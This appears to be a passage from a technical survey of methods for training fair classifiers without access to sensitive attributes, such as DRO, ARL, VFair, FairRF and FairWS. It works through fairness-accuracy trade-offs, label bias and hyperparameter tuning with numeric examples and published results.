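The weakest assumption is that each group makes up at least some share α of the population. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use this assumption to limit the loss of the worst-off group, whichever group that is. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), minimises the average loss under the worst reweighting of the training data, with a limit on how uneven the weights can be. Wang, Guo and colleagues used the same technique with noisy group labels, whereas Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues use none.

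In practice, training minimises the average of max(0, ℓ − t)², where ℓ is a person's loss and t is a threshold. People with a loss below t have no effect on the gradient, and everyone else's gradient is weighted in proportion to ℓ − t. With cross-entropy loss and t = 0.95, a value from the paper's simulation, this excludes everyone whose actual outcome the model assigned a probability above 39%. A person with a loss of 1.95 gets four times the weight of one with a loss of 1.20.

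This protects unknown groups because a group's average loss can exceed t by at most the root mean square of max(0, ℓ − t) within the group. If the group makes up at least a share α of the population, its mean square is at most 1/α times the population's. Therefore

group's average loss ≤ t + √(E[max(0, ℓ − t)²] / α)

Hashimoto and colleagues give a bound of the same form, but it is looser than necessary because its constant is larger (5.7 instead of 2.2 at α = 0.2). When the loss is convex, they find the best t by binary search.

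They designed the method for services whose users leave when the service works badly for them, which makes a small group shrink further each time the developer retrains the model. In a simulation with two groups that began at equal size, ordinary training usually lost accuracy on one of them after about 300 rounds, while DRO kept accuracy at about 0.8. They also trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English or Standard American English and had 1,000 crowd workers try them. In simulations based on the workers' answers, DRO raised median satisfaction among users of African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. Satisfaction with Standard American English fell slightly.

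Hashimoto and colleagues call DRO unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people it protects may not be the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination. Suppose a fifth of borrowers in every group default because of illness, which nothing in the lender's files predicts. These borrowers have the highest losses, so DRO with α = 0.2 treats them as the group to help.

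### An adversary that reweights people

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, assume that a fairly simple function of people's features and outcomes can pick out the groups that matter. Their method, ARL, trains two models in turn. The first minimises a weighted sum of losses, and the second, the adversary, sets the weights to make that sum as large as possible. If the adversary's output for person i is g(xᵢ, yᵢ), a number between 0 and 1, the person's weight is

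wᵢ = 1 + n · g(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ g(xⱼ, yⱼ)

Adding 1 keeps everyone in the training data, and dividing by the sum stops the adversary from raising every weight at once. For four people with adversary outputs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the weights are 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 and 4.

The adversary has to give similar weights to people with similar features and outcomes. A linear adversary, which worked best in the tests, can raise the weight of all low-income borrowers who repaid, but it cannot single out scattered individuals. A more flexible adversary can define smaller groups but is more likely to give high weights to outliers.

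The table shows the AUC for everyone, followed by the AUC for the worst-off group. LSAC is a dataset on law school admissions.

| Training | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.898 / 0.867 | 0.813 / 0.790 | 0.748 / 0.674 |
| DRO, tuned for overall AUC | 0.899 / 0.869 | 0.709 / 0.683 | 0.699 / 0.616 |
| ARL | 0.907 / 0.881 | 0.823 / 0.798 | 0.743 / 0.658 |

ARL improved the worst-off group's AUC by about one point on Adult and LSAC but lowered it on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result partly to errors in the recorded outcomes and partly to groups that are hard to identify. A linear model could predict race from features and outcomes with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC. However, always guessing white would also score well on Adult and LSAC, because most people in those datasets are white.

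### Better accuracy with a wider gap

DRO and ARL aim to improve the model for the worst-off group, which can widen the gap in approval rates. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 80 people in group 0 and 40 in group 1 would repay. A lender approves only the 80 who would repay in group 0, but approves 60 people in group 1, including all 40 who would repay. Its accuracy is 100% for group 0 and 80% for group 1, and the group gap is −0.20. If a better model approves only the 40 who would repay in group 1, accuracy for that group rises to 100%, but the gap grows to −0.40. Both models satisfy equal opportunity because they approve everyone who would repay.

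Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern when they tested ARL in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*. They measured gaps as absolute differences in average scores between the sexes on Adult and LSAC and between racial groups on COMPAS.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 0.856 | 0.046 | 0.089 |
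| Adult, ARL | 0.861 | 0.034 | 0.141 |
| COMPAS, ordinary | 0.681 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| COMPAS, ARL | 0.672 | 0.197 | 0.286 |
| LSAC, ordinary | 0.805 | 0.042 | 0.016 |
| LSAC, ARL | 0.811 | 0.029 | 0.022 |

With ARL, the demographic parity gap grew by more than half on Adult and COMPAS, while the equal opportunity gap shrank. The changes on LSAC were within the variation between runs. But when Zhu and Wang (2022) ran ARL on credit card data in *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes*, with age as the sensitive attribute, the parity gap fell from 0.101 to 0.054 and accuracy fell from 0.731 to 0.578.

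Conversely, closing a gap between groups can leave the worst-off group with a less accurate model. Lahoti and colleagues trained a model with Min-Diff, a penalty that uses recorded sex and race to reduce differences in false positive rates. On Adult, the model's AUC for the worst-off group was 0.835, lower than with ordinary training. On LSAC, it was 0.805, higher than with ARL.

### Evening out losses

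VFair, the method of Wang and colleagues, needs no minimum group size and no adversary. It minimises the standard deviation of individual losses, σ, while keeping the average loss, μ, as low as possible. A small σ limits the difference between groups under any grouping. If two groups with shares p and 1 − p have average losses that differ by d, this difference alone contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance, so

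|d| ≤ σ / √(p(1 − p))

With σ = 0.1, the average losses of two groups of equal size can differ by at most 0.2. If one group makes up 10% of people, the limit rises to 0.33, so small groups get weaker protection.

At each step, person i's gradient has the weight k + (ℓᵢ − μ)/σ. The program sets k to the larger of two values:

- 1 − ∇μ·∇σ / ‖∇μ‖², which prevents a sufficiently small step from raising the average loss.
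- μ/σ, which prevents negative weights.

If μ is 0.4, σ is 0.5 and the second value is larger, k is 0.8. Someone with a loss of zero then has a weight of zero, and someone with a loss of 1.4 has a weight of 2.8.

VFair worked best when the model predicted a number. For COMPAS, Wang and colleagues treated the yes/no outcome as 0 or 1 and measured squared error. The largest difference in error between groups fell from 0.025 to 0.009, while the overall error hardly changed (0.231 and 0.232). On law school data the difference fell from 0.073 to 0.066. On both datasets, DRO predicted about 0.5 for nearly everyone, which almost eliminated the difference between groups but made the model useless. VFair avoids this because it prioritizes the average loss.

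For yes/no decisions, VFair usually brought little improvement without a loss of accuracy. Lowering a good borrower's score from 0.9 to 0.7 brings that person's loss closer to other people's, but the decision stays the same if the cut-off is 0.5. CelebA was an exception. Few of its photographs had the feature the model was predicting, and the worst-off group's F1 score, a measure that ignores correctly predicted negatives, rose from 70.2 to 75.7. VFair takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary model.

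### When high loss marks the wrong people

All three methods give more weight to people with high losses, and a wrong label also causes a high loss. Lahoti and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping outcome labels in the Adult training data and measuring the AUC for women on clean test data. DRO with α = 0.2 did about as well as ARL until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, then its AUC dropped sharply. ARL also got worse, but it is partly protected because its linear adversary cannot pick out random errors.

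That protection does not cover systematic errors. If a court's records overstate reoffending in one district, the adversary can identify the district and give its records more weight, which trains the model to reproduce the false records more closely.

Biased records can also produce unfair predictions with low losses, which these methods mostly don't correct. In *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, Ni, Han and colleagues (2024) grouped COMPAS defendants by how confident a logistic regression was in its prediction. When confidence was below 60%, the true and false positive and negative rates differed by at most 13 percentage points between racial groups. When it was above 80%, they differed by 35 to 37 points. Ni and colleagues suspect that the model had learned biases in the recorded outcomes. Their method uses a second model, initially trained on the low-confidence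 cases, to guide the main one.

### Penalising features related to the attribute

To reduce the gap for one particular attribute, a developer needs some belief about how that attribute shows up in the data. Zhao and colleagues' method, FairRF, asks the developer to name features related to the sensitive attribute, such as marital status and age for sex. The model can still use these features, but training penalises the association between each of them and the model's scores:

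L = prediction loss + λ Σⱼ cⱼRⱼ + β Σⱼ cⱼ²

Here Rⱼ is the absolute covariance between feature j and the scores, summed over people instead of averaged. The feature weights cⱼ cannot be negative and add up to 1. Training alternates between a gradient step on the model and an update of the weights,

cⱼ = max(0, (v − Rⱼ) / (2β)),

with v chosen so that the weights add up to 1. For two features with R₁ = 0.6 and R₂ = 0.2, and β = 0.5, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7.

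The feature more strongly associated with the scores therefore gets the smaller weight. Zhao and colleagues reason that a good penalty should not reduce accuracy much. But the update uses no information about S, so it can shift weight away from the feature that accounts for most of the unfairness. On COMPAS, learned weights still gave higher accuracy and smaller gaps than equal weights. On Adult, they reduced the equal opportunity gap from 0.065 to 0.025 but increased the demographic parity gap from 0.057 to 0.066.

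Zhao and colleagues prove that the method works if the named features correlate strongly enough with S, but the correlation has to be very high. If a feature has a correlation of ρ with S and zero correlation with the decisions, the correlation between S and the decisions can still be as large as √(1 − ρ²). With two groups of equal size and half of applicants approved, this is also the largest possible gap between the groups' approval rates. It is 0.44 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.87 at ρ = 0.5.

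The results were better than this worst case. On Adult, FairRF reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.089 to 0.066 and lowered accuracy from 0.856 to 0.832. The same kind of penalty applied to recorded sex gave a gap of 0.058. On COMPAS, FairRF reduced the gap from 0.171 to 0.143, compared with 0.122 when race was known. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, reran FairRF on Adult and found a smaller improvement, with a gap of 0.075 and an accuracy of 0.846.

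Zhao and colleagues also tested poorly chosen features. Replacing one related feature with an unrelated one made little difference on Adult and raised the gap from 0.143 to 0.154 on COMPAS. With randomly chosen features, the gap on COMPAS was 0.161 and accuracy was lower. On Adult, however, random features gave a gap of 0.057, which was smaller than with the related features. Some random sets probably included related features by chance, and part of the reduction may also come from the penalty making all scores more alike.

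*Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for face photographs that selects the related features automatically. It compares a trained model's accuracy across the values of each recorded attribute, such as nose size, and chooses the attributes with the largest differences, provided they are statistically independent of one another. It then trains a network to separate every combination of the chosen attributes and the outcome. The paper reports less bias by gender and age on two photo collections. The method depends on the chosen attributes being correlated with gender or age, which a large difference in accuracy does not guarantee.

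### Inferring a hidden attribute

A developer can also use the related features to infer a hidden attribute, and penalise that instead of the features themselves. Zhu and Wang's FairWS does this with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that summarises each person's data in a few hidden numbers and learns to reconstruct the data from them. FairWS divides these numbers into two sets. The first is meant to represent the sensitive attribute and helps to reconstruct only the related features and the outcome, while the second helps to reconstruct all the data. After the autoencoder is trained, a second model learns to predict the outcome, with a penalty on the correlation between its predictions and the first set.

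Zhu and Wang sorted people into two clusters using the inferred numbers and compared the clusters with the true attribute. The AUC was 0.73 to 0.79 on three datasets, compared with 0.51 to 0.54, little better than chance, when they clustered the raw features. On Adult, the final model had a gap of 0.054 and an accuracy of 0.842. On the credit card data, where the related information was a network of similar customers, the gap fell from 0.101 to 0.087 and accuracy fell from 0.731 to 0.720. FairRF reduced the gap further, to 0.008, but its accuracy was only 0.561.

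FairWS also needs careful tuning. One setting, β, controls how closely the first set of hidden numbers must follow a standard normal distribution. When β was above 1, the AUC for recovering the attribute dropped to 0.5, the level of chance. A lender without S could not detect this, because measuring the AUC requires S.

Lin and Booth use a mixture model, which assumes that the population consists of a few hidden classes with different distributions of features. They fit the model by repeating two steps.

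1. Calculate each person's probability of belonging to each class, given the current estimates of the classes.
2. Re-estimate each class's size and feature distribution, weighting people by these probabilities.

The final probabilities replace π. The program then removes from every feature the part that these probabilities predict linearly, and fits a logistic regression that penalizes the remaining link between predictions and classes.

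Recovering two classes requires at least three yes/no features, for the same reason that Zhu, Yao and colleagues needed three attribute predictors to estimate error rates without true labels. Even with enough features, the classes may overlap too much to be told apart reliably. With two equally common classes and one normally distributed feature, the class averages must be 3.3 standard deviations apart for the model to classify 95% of people correctly. In Lin and Booth's tests on real data, the AUC for recovering the attribute was 0.70 on Adult, 0.62 on COMPAS and 0.57 on a set of heart measurements.

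They report a gap of 0.058 on Adult with an accuracy of 0.837. That gap is hard to compare with the 0.089 they list for ordinary training, because they measure their own method by a distance they define between the estimated groups. One of their rules for choosing input features also favors the clustering with the smallest such distance, so it may select a clustering that has little to do with the sensitive attribute.

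Even if a mixture model recovers its classes perfectly, those classes may not be the groups that matter for fairness. In the example with 100 applicants, the model could separate women from men when the unfairness is by race. Zhao and colleagues tested an older method that sorts people into clusters and treats the clusters as the groups. On the Adult dataset, it increased the gap from 0.089 to 0.120 and reduced accuracy to 0.560.

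Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, also warn that constraints based on wrongly inferred groups can be ineffective or make a model less fair. Their method, for data in which people are linked in a network, doesn't infer groups and instead uses people's gradients to decide who gets more weight. It relies on the observation that gradients can differ between groups among people the model misclassifies. They report better results than competing methods in most cases, but gradients do not always distinguish the groups. The two groups' gradients barely overlapped on a German credit dataset but overlapped completely on Pokec-z, a social network dataset.

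## What fairness costs in accuracy

The trade-off curve gives the lowest prediction error that any model can reach at each level of unfairness. A trained model's error is usually higher than this minimum because its data are limited or its training method is imperfect. Some of the accuracy that a fair model loses is therefore unavoidable, and the rest comes from how the developer built it. The unavoidable loss can be derived from a formula for the best possible model.

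### The best rule under a fairness penalty

Write η(x) for the probability that a person with features x repays, and g(x) = 1 if the lender approves that person. A lender that refuses everyone makes an error for each person who would have repaid. Approving someone adds an error with probability 1 − η(x) and removes one with probability η(x), so

error = P(Y = 1) + E[(1 − 2η(x)) g(x)]

The group gap is also an average over approved people:

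Δ = E[w(x) g(x)], where w(x) = P(S = 1 | x)/P(S = 1) − P(S = 0 | x)/P(S = 0)

Apart from a factor of n, these are the weights in the weighted estimate.

The best model minimises error + λΔ. Here λ multiplies the signed gap instead of its square, so it is negative when group 1 is at a disadvantage. Each approval adds 1 − 2η(x) + λw(x) to the total, and the lender should approve everyone for whom this is zero or less:

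η(x) ≥ 1/2 + (λ/2) · w(x)

If the lender may use S, then w is 1/P(S = 1) for everyone in group 1 and −1/P(S = 0) for everyone in group 0. Each group gets a single cut-off, as *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) also finds. With two equal groups and λ = −0.1, the cut-offs are 0.40 for group 1 and 0.60 for group 0. When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's cut-off moves further. If group 1 makes up a tenth of applicants and λ = −0.02, its cut-off falls to 0.40, while the other group's rises only to about 0.51.

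The size of λ also measures how much accuracy is lost per unit of reduction in the gap at that point on the curve. At λ = −0.1, closing the gap by one more percentage point lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point. The first reductions usually lower accuracy only slightly because they change decisions about people whose repayment probability is close to 50%. Approving someone with a probability of 49% instead of refusing them raises the expected number of errors by only 0.02. Later reductions affect people about whom the model is more certain, so the curve gets steeper as the gap closes.

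### When the model does not receive the group

Without S as an input, the same rule needs π, the probability that a person belongs to group 1. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) describes the resulting cut-off as one that varies with the demographic makeup at each x. For equal groups and λ = −0.1, the cut-offs for the four types of applicant used earlier are:

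| Type | π | w | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.56 |

The best model that does not receive S therefore still uses an estimate of S. It favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it. For example, a member of group 0 who lives in district 1 benefits from the low cut-off of 0.42, while a member of group 1 who lives in district 4 faces the high one of 0.56.

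Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, objected to this kind of training for that reason. They argue that when other features are correlated with S, a model trained with S but used without it indirectly treats the groups differently, discriminates within groups, and generally gives a worse trade-off than a model that uses S openly. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) illustrates the objection with models that reach parity between men and women by giving weight to hair length. In another example, an admissions model favours applicants in human-computer interaction, a field that more women have historically chosen, over applicants in machine learning. This correction is meant to help women, but it disadvantages those who apply to work on machine learning.

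### Envy within a group

Suppose two members of group 1 apply for a loan. One is a type 4 applicant with a 55% probability of repaying, and the other is a type 1 applicant with a 45% probability. Without a fairness penalty, the lender approves the first and refuses the second, but with the cut-offs in the table, it does the opposite.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, call a classifier envy-free within groups if the correction never causes such a swap between members of the same group. They prove that if no one's features reveal their group with certainty, the best classifier satisfying demographic parity without S is generally not envy-free within groups. The exceptions are corrections that only add approvals and corrections that only withdraw them. If the lender can use S, everyone in a group faces the same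 cut-off, so no such swap can occur.

For models that predict a number, such as a salary, the result covers every fair model, not just the best one. If the most accurate predictions are unfair and the features never determine which group a person belongs to, any model that satisfies demographic parity must change the order of some people within a group. Suppose a fair model kept the order in both groups. Someone at the 70th percentile of its predictions in group 1 would also be at the 70th percentile in group 0, because fairness makes the two distributions identical. With the order unchanged, that person would also have been at the 70th percentile of both groups in the most accurate predictions. The same is true at every percentile, so the most accurate predictions would already have been fair, which contradicts the assumption.

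Divol and Gaucher also found that tightening the lending standard can help an applicant, because the correction needed for parity depends on the basic cut-off. Suppose λ/2 is −0.10 at a basic cut-off of 0.50 but only −0.02 at 0.55. A type 4 applicant then faces a cut-off of 0.62 under the looser standard and 0.574 under the stricter one, so one with a 60% probability of repaying gets a loan only under the stricter standard. In such cases, the lender cannot get the best fair decisions at every standard by giving each person one fair score and moving the cut-off.

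### The added cost of not seeing the group

These swaps also reduce accuracy, because each correction also affects some people in the wrong group. Suppose half of all applicants live in district A, where 55% belong to group 1 and 20% would repay. The rest live in district B, where 45% belong to group 1 and 80% would repay. Repayment depends only on the district, and the groups are equally large. The most accurate model approves everyone in B and no one in A, with an error of 20% and a gap of −0.10.

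If the lender can use S, it can close the gap by approving some members of group 1 in district A. It must approve 5% of all applicants this way, and each approval raises the expected number of errors by 0.6, so the error rises from 20% to 23%. If the lender cannot use S, 45% of any new approvals in A go to group 0. The gap then closes only when the two districts have equal approval rates, where the error is 50%, the same as for refusing everyone. The value of λ is −0.3 with S and −3 without it.

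Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, prove that this difference holds generally under equal opportunity. When the model receives S, the size of λ stays below a fixed bound, however small the limit α on unfairness. Without S, the size of λ grows in proportion to 1/α for some populations.

A large λ also magnifies errors in π. With equal groups, an error of 0.05 in π changes w by 0.2, which moves a person's cut-off by 0.01 if λ is −0.1 but by 0.30 if λ is −3. Hou and Zhang's bound on the extra error of a trained model includes a term for errors in predicting the group, multiplied by λ. Their analysis assumes that the training data include S for everyone, but a lender that must fit π on a small auxiliary set will make larger errors.

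One study simulated a population with five features and compared its method's error with the lowest possible error. The method used 1,000 people for training and another 1,000 to adjust the cut-offs, and was designed to keep the equal opportunity gap below the limit in 95% of runs.

| Error at a limit of | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible, with S | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.161 |
| Lowest possible, without S | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.263 |
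| Trained model, with S | 0.170 | 0.175 | 0.183 |
| Trained model, without S | 0.253 | 0.286 | 0.312 |

Tightening the limit from 0.20 to 0.08 raises the lowest possible error by 0.6 percentage points with S and 4.6 points without it. The models without S are also less accurate at the loosest limit, partly because S helps predict the outcome in this population. The trained models lose some more accuracy because training leaves a safety margin below the limit. At a limit of 0.08, the model without S had an average gap of only 0.043.

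On the Adult data, not knowing the group barely reduced accuracy. With sex as the sensitive attribute S and fairness limits from 0.04 to 0.10, Hou and Zhang's method had an error of 15.0% or 15.1% both with and without S. The correction needed was small, and features such as marital status probably predict sex fairly well. Not knowing the group is likely to reduce accuracy most for a lender whose data predict repayment well but group membership poorly, if the gap between groups is still too large to accept.

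### Spreading the adjustment or concentrating it

A lender that accepts a partial correction also has to decide how to distribute it. Generali Lince and colleagues compare two penalties, for models that predict a number, on the difference between the two groups' distributions of predictions. The squared Wasserstein distance measures how far predictions would have to move to make the distributions equal, and the total variation distance measures how much of the distributions does not overlap.

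Suppose a lender that knows S sets credit limits for two equally large groups. The method pairs people across the groups and adjusts their limits. One pair has limits of $10,000 and $12,000, and another has $4,000 and $12,000. A Wasserstein penalty strong enough to halve the differences gives the first pair $10,500 and $11,500 and the second pair $6,000 and $10,000. A total variation penalty falls only when the limits in a pair become equal. At a suitable strength, it sets both limits in the first pair to $11,000 and leaves the second pair at $4,000 and $12,000.

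The Wasserstein penalty therefore changes most people's predictions a little, while the total variation penalty equalises the pairs that are easy to equalise and leaves the largest differences alone. Generali Lince and colleagues associate the first with egalitarian views of fairness and the second with sufficientarian views, which aim to secure enough for as many people as possible.

Without S, the adjustment also depends on how strongly a person's features predict their group. Within a matched pair, each prediction moves in proportion to the size of w. If someone with π = 0.9 is paired with someone with π = 0.3, the first person's prediction moves twice as far as the second's. People with w = 0, whose features give no information about their group, keep their original predictions.

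The researchers tested both penalties on law students' first-year grades and on crime rates in US communities. The Wasserstein penalty gave better trade-offs, even when they measured unfairness by total variation. Its trade-off curve without S stayed close to that of methods that use S, so lacking S worsened the trade-off only slightly on these data too.

### Estimating the best curve

A developer who knows the lowest possible error at each level of fairness can tell whether a model loses accuracy because of the fairness requirement or because of poor training. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate this error without training a fair model. They need only each person's group and soft label, which is the probability of a positive outcome.

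1. Divide the people into two sets, and estimate the size of each group from the first.
2. Choose a value of λ and calculate the two cut-offs.
3. Apply the cut-offs to the soft labels in the second set. An approved person with a soft label of 0.45 counts as 0.55 of an error, and a refused one as 0.45. The approval rates give the gap.
4. Repeat with other values of λ to trace the curve.

For demographic parity, the search can stop when the size of λ reaches the larger group's share of the population, because the cut-offs are then extreme enough to reach full parity.

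The researchers compared the estimate with four existing methods on simulated data, on photographs that many people had labelled, and on Adult. The estimated error was always lower than the error of the trained fair models, as a lower bound should be. MIFPO, which computes a different bound, sometimes gave lower values than the estimate.

The curve is only as accurate as the soft labels, which on Adult came from a logistic regression. If such a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to people who have a positive outcome only 70% of the time, the method counts 0.1 errors for each approval instead of 0.3, and the curve is too low. A developer might then wrongly conclude that a good model is underperforming.

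The method also covers only models that receive S as an input. Sharma and colleagues suggest extending it with the rule for models without S or with an attribute predictor, though this would require more data. Based on the formulas at the start of this section, the extension would use the cut-off 1/2 + (λ/2) · w(x), count errors in the same way, and calculate the gap as the average of w(x)g(x). There appears to be no published test of this extension, and errors in π would affect both the cut-offs and the estimated gap.

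### What trained models achieve

Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 classifiers. Two had no fairness goal. Of the other twelve, seven rely on recorded sex, three are designed to tolerate errors in it, and two do not use it. The four tasks were to predict public health insurance, employment, law school admission and the readmission of diabetes patients. They ran each classifier ten times, then repeated the tests after randomly flipping between 10% and 90% of the sex labels. They measured fairness with the true sex labels even when the classifiers had been given flipped ones.

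Most classifiers had similar accuracy but differed more in fairness, and no method was best on every dataset. Four methods did consistently well: sample reweighting and exponentiated gradient reduction, which both assume that the group labels are correct; the noise-tolerant method of Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro; and ARL, which uses no group labels. The two robust methods of Wang, Guo and colleagues had poor accuracy at every noise level. Methods designed for noisy group labels were therefore not always better than ordinary fair ones.

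The results for training without the sensitive attribute S are weaker than they look. DRO and ARL achieved fair results on the law school and diabetes data, but ordinary classifiers were already roughly fair on both. On the employment data, where ordinary classifiers were less fair, neither method equalised the odds, and on the insurance data their fairness varied widely between runs.

The noise tests raise a similar doubt. When half of the sex labels are flipped at random, they contain no information about sex. Most of the fair classifiers still stayed close to equal odds, so something other than their fairness constraints must have kept them there. One possible reason is that they did not use sex to make predictions. The comparison cannot test this, because both of its ordinary classifiers used sex.

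The fairness measure is also flawed because it averages the signed differences in true and false positive rates, so opposite differences cancel out. For example, a model gets a perfect score of zero if its approval rate is 10 percentage points lower for women than for men among applicants who would repay, and 10 points higher for women among those who would default.

Newer comparisons confirm that giving up accuracy does not guarantee more fairness. In the medical-data results of *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025), five of eight fairness methods had a lower AUC than ordinary training, and six had a wider gap between groups. Such models are well above the trade-off curve, so better training could improve both accuracy and fairness.

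*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) avoids the trade-off by changing the goal. Its method divides people into groups without using S, trains a classifier for each group, and requires each classifier to be at least as accurate for its own group as any other group's classifier would be. The paper reports better fairness and accuracy than methods with access to S. But this criterion does not require equal approval rates, so the result does not show that demographic parity can be achieved without losing accuracy.

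*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) compares methods' whole curves, not just their best models, using two areas on a plot of accuracy against unfairness. The standard hypervolume is the area covered by a method's good models, and the inverted hypervolume reflects how far its poor models extend. A method can score well on the first and badly on the second if it works at some penalty weights and fails at others.

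### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All these measurements treat the recorded outcomes as correct. Suppose each group has 100 people, 60 of whom would repay if both groups were treated alike. The lender gives late payers in group 0 extra time but records 20 late payers in group 1 as defaults. The records then show 60 good borrowers in group 0 and 40 in group 1.

| Model | Gap | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
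|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the records | −0.20 | 100% | 90% |
| Approves all 60 good borrowers in each group | 0 | 90% | 100% |

Parity actually raises accuracy by ten points, although it appears to lower it by ten when accuracy is measured against the files. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off between accuracy and fairness false because developers measure both on data that they suspect of bias.

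The gain depends on the true repayment rates. If only 50 people in group 1 would repay and the records still show 40, a model that reproduces the records wrongly refuses 10 people. A model that approves 60 people from each group wrongly approves 10 in group 1. Both models have a true accuracy of 95%, so parity produces no gain in this case.

Real data can show the same reversal. *ABCFair* (2024) tested fairness methods on a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels, training every model on the biased ones. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones. The methods with the better trade-off on biased labels also did worse than the others on unbiased labels. A developer who picks a method by its trade-off on biased labels may therefore pick the one that best reproduces the bias.

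Biased outcomes affect equal opportunity more than demographic parity. In the example, the model that reproduces the records approves every borrower recorded as good in both groups, so its measured equal opportunity gap is zero, but its true gap is 40/60 − 60/60 = −0.33. Demographic parity does not use outcomes, so its measured gap of −0.20 is correct. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) also finds, in theory and in experiments, that decisions under a demographic parity constraint are more robust to biased labels, while constraints on true positive rates generally fail.

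*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) measured the effect of label errors by changing positive outcomes to negative ones for the disadvantaged group. This harmed fairness considerably more than reducing the number of people from that group in the training data, and even flipping a fifth of the positives could have a sizeable effect. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline regions in photographs. When label corruption on CelebA increased from 50% to 75%, the measured gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

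*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) proposes reweighting training examples so that training on the recorded labels is equivalent to training on the true ones. The proof assumes that, apart from the bias, whoever assigned the labels was trying to be accurate. Recorded outcomes alone cannot confirm this. In the lending example, the lender's files would look the same if 20 more people in group 1 had really defaulted, so the lender would have to find out how it had treated late payers in each group.

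## Choosing the penalty weight and checking the result

To decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, the lender can train a model with each of several values of λ and compare the models on validation data, which covers people not used in training. In the four-type example, a lender that limits the gap in average scores to 0.04 would choose λ = 10 over λ = 1, because only λ = 10 meets the limit.

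Choosing λ on fairness alone can produce a model that gives everyone the same prediction, which is fair but useless. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) therefore tracks accuracy as well. It first chooses the network's size, learning rate and other settings with λ at zero. It then trains models with those settings over a range of λ values and compares their accuracy and fairness on validation data. A separate test set stays unused until the end.

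The lender also has to decide when to stop training. It can save the model after each pass through the data, treat every combination of λ and stopping point as a candidate, and choose the most accurate candidate whose gap is within the limit.

The more candidates the lender compares, the more likely it is to choose one whose measured gap is small by chance. Suppose ten models all have a true gap of −0.08, and each measured gap has a standard error of 0.036. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will average less than 0.03 in absolute value. Models measured on the same people share some of their errors, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) warns of the same problem when a validation set is reused, and uses extra datasets created for tuning.

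*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, 2026) proposes judging a value of λ by the range of results it can produce. The procedure resamples the data many times, splits each sample into training and validation parts, and trains models on resampled versions of the training part. This gives a spread of gaps and accuracies for each λ. The lender can score this spread with a loss that, for example, penalizes a gap 0.01 above the limit nine times as much as a gap 0.01 below it. Because the procedure resamples people before splitting them, copies of the same person can end up in both parts and make a flexible model look better than it is. Splitting first would avoid this.

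### Ranking models with pseudo-groups

All of these procedures need S in the validation data. Without it, the lender can only estimate each candidate's gap. An inaccurate estimate can still be useful for choosing λ if it ranks the candidates correctly.

*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (Veldanda, Brugere et al., 2023) relies on this in a method called Antigone. The method assumes that an ordinary model makes more mistakes about the disadvantaged group, so it needs no recorded attributes or attribute predictor.

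1. Train several ordinary models with different learning rates, stopping points and other settings.
2. For each model, divide the validation set into people it predicted correctly and people it got wrong. The first set stands in for the advantaged group and the second for the disadvantaged group.
3. Compare the average features of the two sets, and keep the division for which the averages are furthest apart.
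4. Measure each fair candidate's gap between these pseudo-groups. Among the candidates with acceptable accuracy, choose the one with the smallest gap.

Let α be the share of the pseudo-advantaged set that really belongs to the disadvantaged group, and β the share of the pseudo-disadvantaged set that really belongs to the advantaged group. If these labelling errors are unrelated to a candidate's decisions among people in the same true group, then

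gap between pseudo-groups = (1 − α − β) × true gap

The constant is the same for every candidate, so the ranking is correct. The same algebra explains step 3. The distance between the two sets' average features is (1 − α − β) times the distance between the true groups' averages, so the division with the largest distance has the fewest labelling errors.

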